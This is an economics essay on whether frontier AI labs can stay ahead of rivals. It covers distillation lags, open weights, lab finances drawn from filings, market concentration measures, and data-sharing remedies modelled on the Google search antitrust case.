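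A lab can recover the cost of a better model only while rivals have nothing as good. Suppose a new model initially earns $500 million a month in gross profit, meaning revenue minus serving costs. Even without copying, customers will leave as the frontier moves on. If gross profit halves every twelve weeks, like the revenue share of a typical frontier version on OpenRouter, the model earns about $2 billion in total. Now suppose that a copy appears and pushes the price down to the cost of serving, so the lab earns nothing more from the model:

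| Time until a copy appears | Gross profit earned by then | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.44 billion | 22% |
| 3 months | $1.05 billion | 53% |
| 6 months | $1.55 billion | 78% |
| 12 months | $1.9 billion | 95% |

A lab that spent $1.5 billion on the model roughly breaks even with a six-month lead and loses $450 million with a three-month lead. Extending the lead from six months to twelve adds much less than extending it from three to six, because newer models have already taken most of the customers.

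The example overstates the lab's losses. Closed models have kept most of OpenRouter's traffic despite much cheaper open-weight rivals, so a copy does not immediately eliminate the lab's margin. The twelve-week halving also includes some sales lost to followers, so the example counts those losses twice.

A short lead barely changes the number of leaders. If every leader can earn money for only three months, the effect is like shrinking the market to 53% of its size. In the market of 1,000 with F0 = 10, a = 20 and γ = 4, each firm's sunk cost falls from 77.5 to about 44 and quality drops from 1.95 to 1.67, but the number of firms only falls from 3.59 to 3.48. Leaders spend less because they can earn less, and the lower earnings also make entry less attractive.

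Copying raises the number of leaders when it happens before a lab has earned much from its improvement. MiniMax could start collecting outputs from a new Claude model within a day, but a follower still has to train its own model on them. As long as that training takes months, copying mostly shortens the lead. Followers who copy also depend on the leaders, because there will be less to copy if the leaders cut their spending.

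Leaders can protect themselves by replacing their models quickly. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score 84 days after Fable 5 reached Ergo's score, and by December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2. So a follower three months behind tends to match a model just as customers are leaving that model. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as "in a state of perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

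### Why some developers give their models away

Entrants can also build on open-weight models, which give them a free starting point a few months behind the frontier. But everyone else gets the same starting point, so few buyers will pay much for a model that is no better than the free ones. Open weights therefore cut the cost of building a basic model but raise the quality a model needs before a lab can charge for it.

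Giving a model away can make commercial sense. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own chips, so it could spread much further than Moonshot could take it alone. The episode also shows a limit on copying, because a lab that matches a leader's model still needs as much computing capacity as the leader to serve it.

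Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse how open an established developer should be when it expects competition. Their analysis covers two periods. In the first, the developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to disclose, and a business customer adapts the AI model for its own product. In the second, an entrant offers a competing AI model, and the customer stays or switches.

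More disclosure makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But some of what the customer can reuse, such as published tools and settings, also makes the entrant's model cheaper to adopt. Against this, the customer learns from experience how to work with the first developer's model, and that experience does not carry over to the entrant's. The best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

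| Strategy | Learning | Licence fee | Openness | Customer's choice in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Switches to the entrant |
| Defend | Stronger | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

When learning is weak, the developer will lose the customer anyway, so it earns as much as it can beforehand. Once learning is strong enough to make keeping the customer worthwhile, the developer withholds information that would help a rival. When learning is very strong, the developer becomes more open again and charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, and the experience gained from that use keeps the customer. Requiring full openness can backfire here, because the developer may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee.

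The model leaves out the kind of copying that worries frontier labs, because it treats the quality of the underlying AI models as fixed and lets openness affect only the cost of adapting them. It also describes an established developer, whereas most open-weight developers are followers with fewer customers to lose. But it suggests that a follower may become less open as it succeeds. Meta, which had made its Llama weights widely available, released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed. An entrant that relies on free weights therefore depends on developers that may stop publishing them once they catch up.

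### What could lengthen the lead

Followers can't distil a model they can't use, so leaders could keep their most powerful models to themselves or, as Epoch AI notes, offer them only to selected customers. They would lose sales, and Sutton's viability condition would still require them to cover their costs. But a lab could use a hidden model for its own research and sell a smaller one distilled from it. Rivals could then copy only the smaller model, and many customers would barely notice the difference if GPT-5-mini is any guide. Raschka's dates leave out private models, so they may understate how far ahead the leaders are.

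Restrictions on access to public models have worked less well. Anthropic says three Chinese labs collected millions of answers from Claude, even though it does not sell Claude in China. It has since tightened its checks on new accounts and is working on ways to make outputs less useful for distillation. These measures make copying more expensive, but 100 billion tokens cost $2 million, so the price could rise a great deal before a serious lab gave up. Restrictions would do more if they reduced how much a follower can collect before the next model comes out.

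Leaders can copy too, and they can apply what they learn on a larger scale. An entrant with a data-efficient method therefore needs to keep it secret long enough to build a lead, which is harder if it publishes its weights or papers. Even if leaders copy nothing new, the compute gap may grow, because American labs are building enormous data centres while export controls limit Chinese labs' access to chips.

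AI systems that do research could give leaders a more lasting advantage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. A leader has better models for this work than anyone else, at least until it releases them, and more compute to run copies of them. But followers can also use public models to speed up their own research, and METR's estimate covers only one lab.

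The lag has not grown much so far. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is about three. But the same lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a model three months ahead can handle tasks 1.35 times as long as its rival can, and if they double every 3.6 months, it can handle tasks 1.8 times as long. If progress sped up in this way, a follower that still needed three months to copy each model would fall further behind in capability.

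## Checking spending, entry and market shares for escalation

If the leading labs are escalating, their research spending should rise roughly in proportion to the market's revenue, while few firms stay near the frontier and newcomers end up selling cheaper models behind it. If cheaper data is eroding the leaders' advantage, research spending should fall relative to revenue and more firms should reach the frontier, including some that started with little data or money.

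The evidence so far fits escalation better, but the market is young and growing so fast that some of the usual measures are hard to interpret.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, led to the most detailed look yet at a frontier lab's finances. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took annual revenue from the filing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) gives the compute bill for 2023. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) gives the bill for 2025, which was three times that of 2024. The third-quarter figures come from the research firm Sacra.

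| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.60 |
| 2024 | $386 million | about $2.4 billion | about $6.30 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.59 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

Some of this compute serves customers, and that part would grow with sales under any theory. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% in a year. The total compute bill rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Subtracting the cost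 of serving customers leaves about $1.3 billion for the first half of 2025 and $6.5 billion a year later, presumably almost all for research. Consistent with this, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the compute served customers.

Research compute rose about fivefold in a year. A setup cost would not have risen like this, because the cost of building a model of any given quality has been falling. Anthropic is spending more because it chooses to build better models.

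But revenue rose fourteenfold over the same year, so research compute fell from 113% of revenue to 40%. That fall could reasonably be evidence of erosion. The ratio then rose slightly in the third quarter, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. We can't tell from one unusual quarter whether the ratio has stopped falling.

### Why research takes so much of revenue

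Research spending also includes salaries and other costs. Kahn puts the total at $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026, or 60% of revenue. (Kahn describes all of this as computing and infrastructure, but it is more than the entire compute bill, so it must include other costs.)

In Sutton's model, each firm's sunk spending is 1/N of its revenue, or a quarter to a third with three or four firms. If the model held exactly, a ratio of 60% would leave room for only 1.7 firms. The ratio is so high mostly because labs, like biotechnology firms, pay for research before they sell the result, and their sales grow greatly in between.

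Suppose research spending settles at 27% of the sales it eventually supports, as it does when γ is 4. If revenue multiplies by g each year and the sales come L years after the research, research spending will be 27% × g^L of current revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year. At that rate, a four-month delay raises the ratio from 27% to nearly 60%. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate a one-year delay would raise it to 92%.

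Some combination of growth and delay can explain almost any ratio, so this doesn't confirm the theory. A better test will come when growth slows. With the same four-month delay, the ratio would be 34% if Anthropic's revenue were only doubling each year, and 27% if it stopped growing. A ratio that levelled off near those values would fit escalation, but a fall to 10% or 5% while the market was still growing would be strong evidence against it.

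### OpenAI, Google and two Chinese labs

Press reports revealed OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, revenue was $13.1 billion and costs were $34 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Even if half of those costs went on serving customers, selling and administration, the other half would be 130% of revenue.

By August 2026, OpenAI's monthly revenue was equivalent to $40 billion a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). It had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing threefold a year, only a little more slowly than its revenue. Escalation predicts a steady ratio of spending to revenue, and OpenAI's record is closer to this than Anthropic's, although OpenAI's compute spending includes the compute used to serve customers.

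Google is missing from this comparison because its AI lab is part of Alphabet and has no comparable public accounts of its own. Google can also pay for research out of its advertising profits, so its lab could stay at the frontier for years without covering its own costs.

MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Epoch AI set them beside press figures for Anthropic:

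| Lab | Period | Revenue | Research compute | Research compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | 91% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | 268% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | 678% |

Anthropic spent about 22 times as much per month on research compute as MiniMax, and 11 times as much as Z.ai. But the two Chinese labs spent much more relative to their sales. Even though they could copy the leaders and use compute efficiently, their sales did not cover the cost of their research. Both companies were young, and their revenue may since have caught up, so these figures are better evidence of the cost of following the frontier than of whether the two firms will survive.

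### Paper losses and investors' money

The largest losses in the headlines have little to do with the cost of AI. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value with the company. Its operating loss, which leaves out such charges, was $693 million.

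*Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter and attributes it largely to computing costs. But the entire compute bill was less than $10 billion, and Sacra puts the operating loss at $567 million, so compute cannot explain most of the net loss.

Anthropic was close to breaking even in 2026, but this does not show that the market has reached the point where firms just cover their sunk costs. Its $974 million operating profit in the second quarter depended partly on a temporary discount. Analytics Drift reports that Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June for a computing cluster that normally costs it $1.25 billion a month. A 40% discount over those two months would account for the whole profit. However, the third-quarter loss includes about $2 billion for matching donations, without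 which Anthropic would have made a profit.

OpenAI's losses in 2025 were much larger and came from its operations. Investors are still covering such losses, so a lab's ability to raise money does not prove that the market can support it. Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so customers have paid for most of what it has spent.

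### How much of the spending is sunk

Almost all of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research in the first half of 2026 is sunk. If the company left the market, it would keep its models, but a typical frontier model's sales fade within months.

The chips themselves are different, because other firms want them. Elon Musk's lab xAI built the Colossus cluster to train its own models. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which rents Colossus to Anthropic until May 2029 for about $15 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is probably used outside frontier AI, so a lab that gave up could find tenants there too. The lab might not get a good price, since the conditions that drive one lab out of the market would probably reduce everyone's demand for chips.

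A firm that rents chips takes on an obligation instead of acquiring an asset. Reports on Anthropic's commitments give different totals, partly because they count different contracts. Kahn counted at least $475 billion in cloud computing, much of which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Rubio-Licht reported that the total had passed $895 billion by November, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Those payments due before the end of 2030 average roughly $105 billion a year, one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

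Anthropic's customers have promised far less, about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract as of June, and many can leave with little or no notice. If demand weakened, Anthropic would have reason to cut prices to fill capacity it had already paid for. An entrant therefore cannot count on the leaders to scale back and leave it customers.

Much of the capacity will serve customers, so only part of this commitment is spending on quality. A lab that could sublet half of the capacity would lose much less by leaving the market. But in Sutton's model, a large market can hold the same number of firms even if each firm recovers half of every cost.

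Failed labs recover some of their costs by selling their staff and technology. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the employees of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence (Korinek and Vipra, 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*). Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. These deals reduced investors' losses but also moved scarce researchers from small labs to large firms.

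### Counting the firms near the frontier

The number of frontier labs depends heavily on how close to the leader a lab has to be to count as one. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra listed the leading labs' scores on LMSYS, a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. OpenAI was first with 1,340 points. Google was 37 points behind, xAI 50 and Anthropic 54. Meta, which gave its models away, was 73 behind.

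A limit of 40 points gives two frontier labs, and a limit of 60 gives four. The same source counts 16 labs that had passed the original GPT-4, but that model was 154 points behind the leader and had been on sale for 20 months. Customers now leave old models so quickly that matching one of that age would not make a lab a serious rival to the leaders.

The table uses a limit of 60 points for 2024. It uses a lag of about three months for the later years because the best comparisons with followers are in months.

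| Date | Labs near the frontier | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI | 1 |
| November 2024 | OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic | 4 |
| Late 2025 | The same four, with the best Chinese open-weight models about three months behind | 4–5 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, with Moonshot about three months behind | 3–4 |

A looser limit of six months would add Amazon in December 2026, and perhaps SpaceX and Meta. It would also have added more Chinese labs in 2025. So the exact number of firms is uncertain, but it has not clearly risen since 2024.

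Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew from about $18 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026. If labs had to pay only a fixed setup cost, that growth would raise the number of firms from four to about ten under the formula N = √(S/F0). Cheaper data should have added still more. Building a lab takes time, however, so some of those firms may still enter.

The success of xAI, the most successful entrant, does not support the claim that cheaper training data erodes the leaders' advantage. Musk founded the company in March 2023, and within 17 months it had a model in the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Musk had the money, and xAI also had access to data from the social network X. Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model, also has plenty of money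 and data.

Moonshot is better evidence for erosion, because it got within about three months of the leaders with far less compute. But it followed an approach that other labs had already developed, and may have used their models' outputs, so its rise does not show that needing less data is enough to bring a lab to the frontier.

Firms betting directly on data efficiency have not yet had much time or, by the leaders' standards, much money. The $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised would have covered less than two days of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

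Many more companies have entered below the frontier. By November 2024, LMSYS listed more than a hundred notable models, some of which competed by being small enough to run on a laptop or phone. Users had also made over a hundred thousand custom versions of ChatGPT. This growth is consistent with both escalation and erosion, since a new app that runs on Claude does not compete with Anthropic.

### Market shares depend on the market's boundary

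The Herfindahl index, which Román used to compare Chilean shops, varies widely for AI depending on how the market is defined. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18, equivalent to fewer than about six equal-sized firms.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of 0.115 for the use of frontier models across about a dozen providers. By this measure, models are the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain. The index is 0.14 for cloud computing, 0.42 for the fast memory that AI chips need, and 0.81 for the advanced packaging of those chips. An entrant with a data-efficient method would still depend on these suppliers.

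Revenue is much more concentrated than usage. The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster* carries the headline that Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of AI start-ups' revenue. In August 2026, the two companies' sales were running at about $65 billion and $40 billion a year. Those figures allow rough calculations for several boundaries:

| What counts as the market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
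|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models (Akimitsu) | 0.115 | 8.7 |
| Sales by Anthropic, OpenAI and a Google assumed to be as large as OpenAI | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Sales by all AI start-ups | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Sales by Anthropic and OpenAI only | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Revenue is the better measure for Sutton's theory because it pays for research. A cheap open-weight model can handle a lot of text and earn almost nothing. But the start-up figure leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which makes the market look more concentrated than it is. The row that includes Google is probably the most realistic, although Google's size in it is a guess.

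Anthropic and OpenAI may also count revenue differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when Anthropic sells through a cloud company, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies. If they kept 20% of those payments, Anthropic's $65 billion would fall to $58.5 billion and its share of the two companies' sales would fall from 62% to 59%, which would hardly change the index.

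Measured concentration in 2023 also depended on whether OpenAI and Microsoft are counted as one seller. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Counting OpenAI and Microsoft separately gives a concentration index of at least 0.25. Combining them, because Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, gives an index of at least 0.48, the equivalent of about two equal firms.

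OpenAI's technology had 69% of the market in 2023, but by August 2026 OpenAI was selling less than Anthropic. A leader can lose its position quickly, as leading supermarket chains and chipmakers also did, without the market becoming much less concentrated.

### Monopoly or a few fierce rivals

Korinek and Vipra wrote the first version of their paper in September 2023, when GPT-4 had a large lead. Brookings published that version, which described the market's strong tendency towards concentration. By November 2024 they described fierce competition, but they still saw "a growing force towards natural monopoly" because frontier models were becoming so expensive that a market of a given size could support fewer labs. The market was also growing, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

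Revenue has grown faster than compute spending so far at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Sutton's theory also gives a reason to doubt that costs will outgrow the market for long. The cost of staying at the frontier depends on how much the labs choose to spend, and they would have little reason to triple their budgets every year for a market that was only going to double. If they did, the formula N = √(S/F) implies that a market supporting four labs would support 3.3 after one year and 2.2 after three. If they raised spending in step with sales, the number would stay at four.

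Today's revenue gives a rough idea of how many leading labs the market can pay for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 15% of its revenue on serving customers. If OpenAI had the same margin, the two companies' combined sales of $105 billion a year would leave about $89 billion after serving costs. That would pay for 4.6 labs with the research budget Anthropic had in that half-year, about $19 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic's compute spending jumped in the third quarter. If research kept the same share of it, the annual research budget would be about $35 billion, and $89 billion would pay for only 2.5 such labs. The calculation leaves out Google's sales, which would raise the number of labs, and the costs of selling and administration, which would lower it.

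A price war could still produce a monopoly by driving prices down to the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in 2024, when many observers believed prices barely covered that cost. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 instead show a wide margin, even after allowing for the cloud companies' share, and several labs can stay in business on margins like that.

Competition in quality has remained intense, as Sutton's theory predicts. OpenAI updated its models seven times in the 20 months after it released GPT-4, sometimes soon after a rival had taken first place. In November 2024, people preferred OpenAI's best model to Anthropic's only 58% of the time. If AI were a natural monopoly, one lab's lead should have been growing.

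Korinek and Vipra also describe how one lab could pull ahead of its rivals by using its own models for research. Sutton's model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that every firm pays the same amount for the same quality. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

This kind of advantage has not yet shown up in sales. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz judged that the company had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% that quarter, after more than doubling in the previous one.

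## Choosing a remedy, with web search as the test of data sharing

A regulator who believes that data keeps new firms out can order the leader to share it. Unlike a better training method, this cuts costs only for the leader's rivals. In the earlier example, where an entrant paid four times as much for data as the leader, a tenfold fall in the price of data still left the entrant with a cost disadvantage of 3% to 15%. If the leader had to share its data at the price it paid, the disadvantage would disappear.

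The entrant would then have the same costs as the leaders, and γ would still limit how many such firms the market could hold. Data sharing should help most where one firm leads mainly because of its data. Many people think web search is such a market, because Google has about 90% of it and learns from what its users click.

### How much more data improves search results

Popular queries have a higher click-through rate (how often people click on the results) than rare ones, partly because they are easier to answer. To isolate the effect of data, He, Kannan and colleagues, in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, followed the same new queries on two large search engines as data on them built up. The click-through rate rose by about two percentage points over a query's first thousand clicks. Comparing popular queries with rare ones would have suggested a gain of about 20 points.

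Two percentage points may still matter to an entrant. He et al. give the example of an entrant that starts with a rate of 60% when the established engines have 70%. A gain of two or three points would close 20–30% of that gap.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) tested such an entrant. Cliqz, a small German search engine, produced results for 5,000 queries in April 2020 using between 0.1% and 100% of its user data, without changing its algorithm. People then rated the results for 493 of the queries without knowing whether they came from Cliqz, Google or Bing.

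For popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once Cliqz used about a fifth of its data. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all of its data. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so Klein and colleagues concluded that data sharing is necessary for competition in search, but probably not sufficient.

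The 74% partly reflects how small Cliqz's sample was. A query that its users typed once a week may be common on Google. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that queries with fewer than 100 searches a year made up 39% of the total on Bing. A tiny search engine therefore has much more to gain from Google's data than Bing does.

Allcott and colleagues used the search records of 43,991 queries that were new to Bing to estimate how much it gains from more data. People who search for a news story late may click less than those who search early, so they counted only changes in clicks caused by changes in the top result. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same amount to the click-through rate. With Google's data, Bing's rate for the top result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest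 because it requires strong assumptions, but their estimates are close to those of He and colleagues over the range both studied.

### Whether users respond to better results

A better search engine gains market share only if people notice the improvement and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this on 2,354 desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept using it afterwards. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

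Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46% of those who had accepted were still using it. Some preferred it, but others had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people paid to use Bing. They rated the results worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. The true fall could be as large as nine points.

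Allcott and colleagues combined these results with their estimate of the value of data to predict the effect of several policies:

| Policy | Google's share of the Google–Bing market | Change in benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Browser asks users to choose | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |
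| Bing is the permanent default | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

Data sharing has almost no effect because Bing's results improve only slightly and most Google users never see them. Even if users know how good Bing is and pay attention to their choice, sharing lowers Google's predicted share only from 75.7% to 75.6%. The effect is still small if users respond to quality as strongly as the experiment allows.

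Three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google, and Microsoft supplied the search records. But Microsoft would benefit from receiving Google's data, so its involvement does not obviously explain a finding that the data is worth little. The study also covers only Bing, which already has a great deal of data. It does not show that sharing would be useless to a new Cliqz. (The original Cliqz closed shortly after the experiment.)

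### The order against Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying browser and phone makers to make it the default. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share data. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that he regarded some of Google's user data as a product of its illegal conduct. This reasoning would not apply to an AI lab that had gathered its data lawfully.

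The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia requires Google to give "Qualified Competitors" two kinds of data at marginal cost. One is a list of the web pages in its index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. The other is the user data behind two of Google's ranking systems, which Google must provide at least twice. Google does not have to share its algorithms or trained language models.

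Rivals can also show Google's search results under five-year licences, for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a smaller share after that. The falling limit gives them a reason to build their own search engines. The licences cover only queries from human users, so an AI lab could not use them to collect results for millions of machine-written queries.

AI firms may benefit from the order. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, a firm qualifies by showing that it will use the data to compete with Google in search or AI, and the judgment lets recipients use the data to serve users of a generative AI product. The data would help a chatbot find and rank web pages, but lists of pages and records of clicks would do little to teach a model to write software.

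Google appealed in January 2026 and objected to sharing data with AI companies such as OpenAI (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). In May, Mehta refused to pause the order because it was too early to judge the harm. He said the licence terms, privacy safeguards and list of recipients were "far from established" (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*). The government must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause (MLex, 2026).

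Google is asking the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, while the government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

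The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engines to share data on users' queries with other search engines that ask for it, without proof of illegal conduct. Only providers of online search engines are entitled to the data, so an AI firm qualifies only if its product counts as one. A firm whose chatbot searches the web has a better case than one that only sells access to a model.

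### How far search resembles frontier AI

In both markets, extra data brings diminishing returns, and the leaders collect some data for free by serving customers. Both also have many rare requests, and a small firm sees few examples of each to learn from. A lab with few customers may build a model that handles common programming tasks well but fails on unusual ones, much as Cliqz's search engine did on rare queries.

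The customers are less alike. Search is free, and most people keep the engine that came with their browser, while developers on OpenRouter pay for each use and often move to a better model within weeks. Search users' weak response to quality is therefore a poor guide to how those developers would respond. It may be a better guide to people who use a chatbot app because they know its name.

The small improvement in Bing's results is more relevant to AI. Bing's click-through rate would rise by about 5.5%. If searchers valued that as much as OpenRouter developers value a 5.5% longer time horizon, which is a guess, Bing's share would rise only from 11% to about 12%.

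Search also differs from AI in what its data costs. A search engine collects clicks at almost no cost, so it would keep collecting them even if it had to share them. AI labs pay for much of their best data, such as expert answers and reinforcement-learning environments. If a lab had to share these with rivals, it would have less reason to buy them. Even a rival that received all of a leader's data would still need compute and staff, which probably account for most of the cost of a frontier model.

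### What each remedy would change

Regulators have other options besides data sharing. Sutton's model helps to compare them, because each changes a different part of it:

| Remedy | What it changes | Likely effect on frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing usage records | Lowers an entrant's F0 and a to the leaders' level | A rival short of data may join the leaders, but the limit stays the same |
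| Sharing data that labs buy | Raises γ | Slightly more labs, with less reason to buy data |
| Public compute for one entrant | Lowers that firm's costs | May change which labs survive |
| Public compute for every lab | Lowers F0 or a | Few extra labs unless the grants grow with the market |
| Limits on exclusive deals and mergers | Firms' conduct | Can remove concentration above the floor |
| Allowing distillation or requiring openness | Makes copying easier | More labs only if copies arrive very quickly |

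When labs must share the data they buy, they can get ahead only by spending more on compute and staff. This has the same effect as preventing every lab from getting more data, which in the earlier example raised the limit only from 3.7 firms to 4.0.

Public compute grants must be very large to make room for another leader. In the example market of 1,000, four equal firms would each spend 75 and earn only 62.5, so each would need a grant of about 13, more than the entire setup cost of 10. If the market grew to 100,000, each would need about 790. A grant to only one of them would leave the other three losing money, and one of those might drop out of the next generation. AI spending is already so large that a billion dollars would have paid for only about nine days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

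Limits on exclusive deals and mergers don't lower the minimum concentration set by γ, but firms can push concentration above that minimum. A leader might buy a promising rival, or pay phone makers to keep rival assistants off their phones. The Google judgment already bans such payments to phone makers and limits deals for placing Google's AI products to one year. Defaults also affected search users' habits far more than data did.

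A rule about defaults can still harm users. Allcott and colleagues think Bing would probably buy the default position if Google could not pay for it. They estimate that this would cut Google's share by 39 percentage points but cost the average user $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would not switch back. Having people try Bing for two weeks and then choose avoids most of that harm. A similar trial might help a little-known AI assistant, if people underestimate it as they underestimated Bing.

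As long as copying takes months, allowing or banning distillation changes how far followers trail the leaders more than it changes the number of leaders. If half of every improvement reached rivals before sales began, the example market would hold 5.3 firms instead of 3.6, but each firm's sunk spending would fall from 77.5 to 36, and the industry's total would fall by about a third. Quality might fall by less than spending, because firms would also benefit from one another's discoveries.

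### The case against intervening

Abbott (2026) argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* that data is useful to AI firms but is not a lasting barrier to entry. Rivals can license data, generate it, distil another model, start from open weights or specialise in a field where a small, well-chosen dataset is enough. American competition law punishes firms for conduct that excludes rivals, not for owning something rivals want. Abbott would investigate exclusive contracts and acquisitions of promising rivals but would not force firms to share data, because sharing reduces their incentive to collect and clean it.

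Google's history supports the idea that rivals can work around a lack of data. It challenged Yahoo in the late 1990s by ranking pages according to the links between them, which any firm could collect. Klein and colleagues note that Google did not use records of clicks until 2001.

Abbott's evidence from AI is weaker. He cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, but this shows that old capability got cheaper. He also cites a narrowing gap between open and closed models on some benchmarks, which may reflect a ceiling on test scores or followers' use of the leaders' outputs. Neither trend shows that more firms can afford to lead. Abbott is right that most AI businesses don't need a frontier model, but this affects the number of firms selling AI rather than the number that can lead.

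He also warns that regulation protects large firms, because start-ups find it harder to pay for lawyers and audits. That is a good argument about small AI businesses, but at the frontier a fixed legal bill is another setup cost. In a large market it should deter few potential leaders, for the same reason that a lower setup cost attracts few.

Sharing is also difficult in practice. AEI's *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* asks how Google can anonymize searches while keeping the data useful. A rare query may identify the person who typed it, but rare queries are also the ones a small search engine most needs help with. Sharing chatbot conversations would raise the same problem, often with more personal detail.

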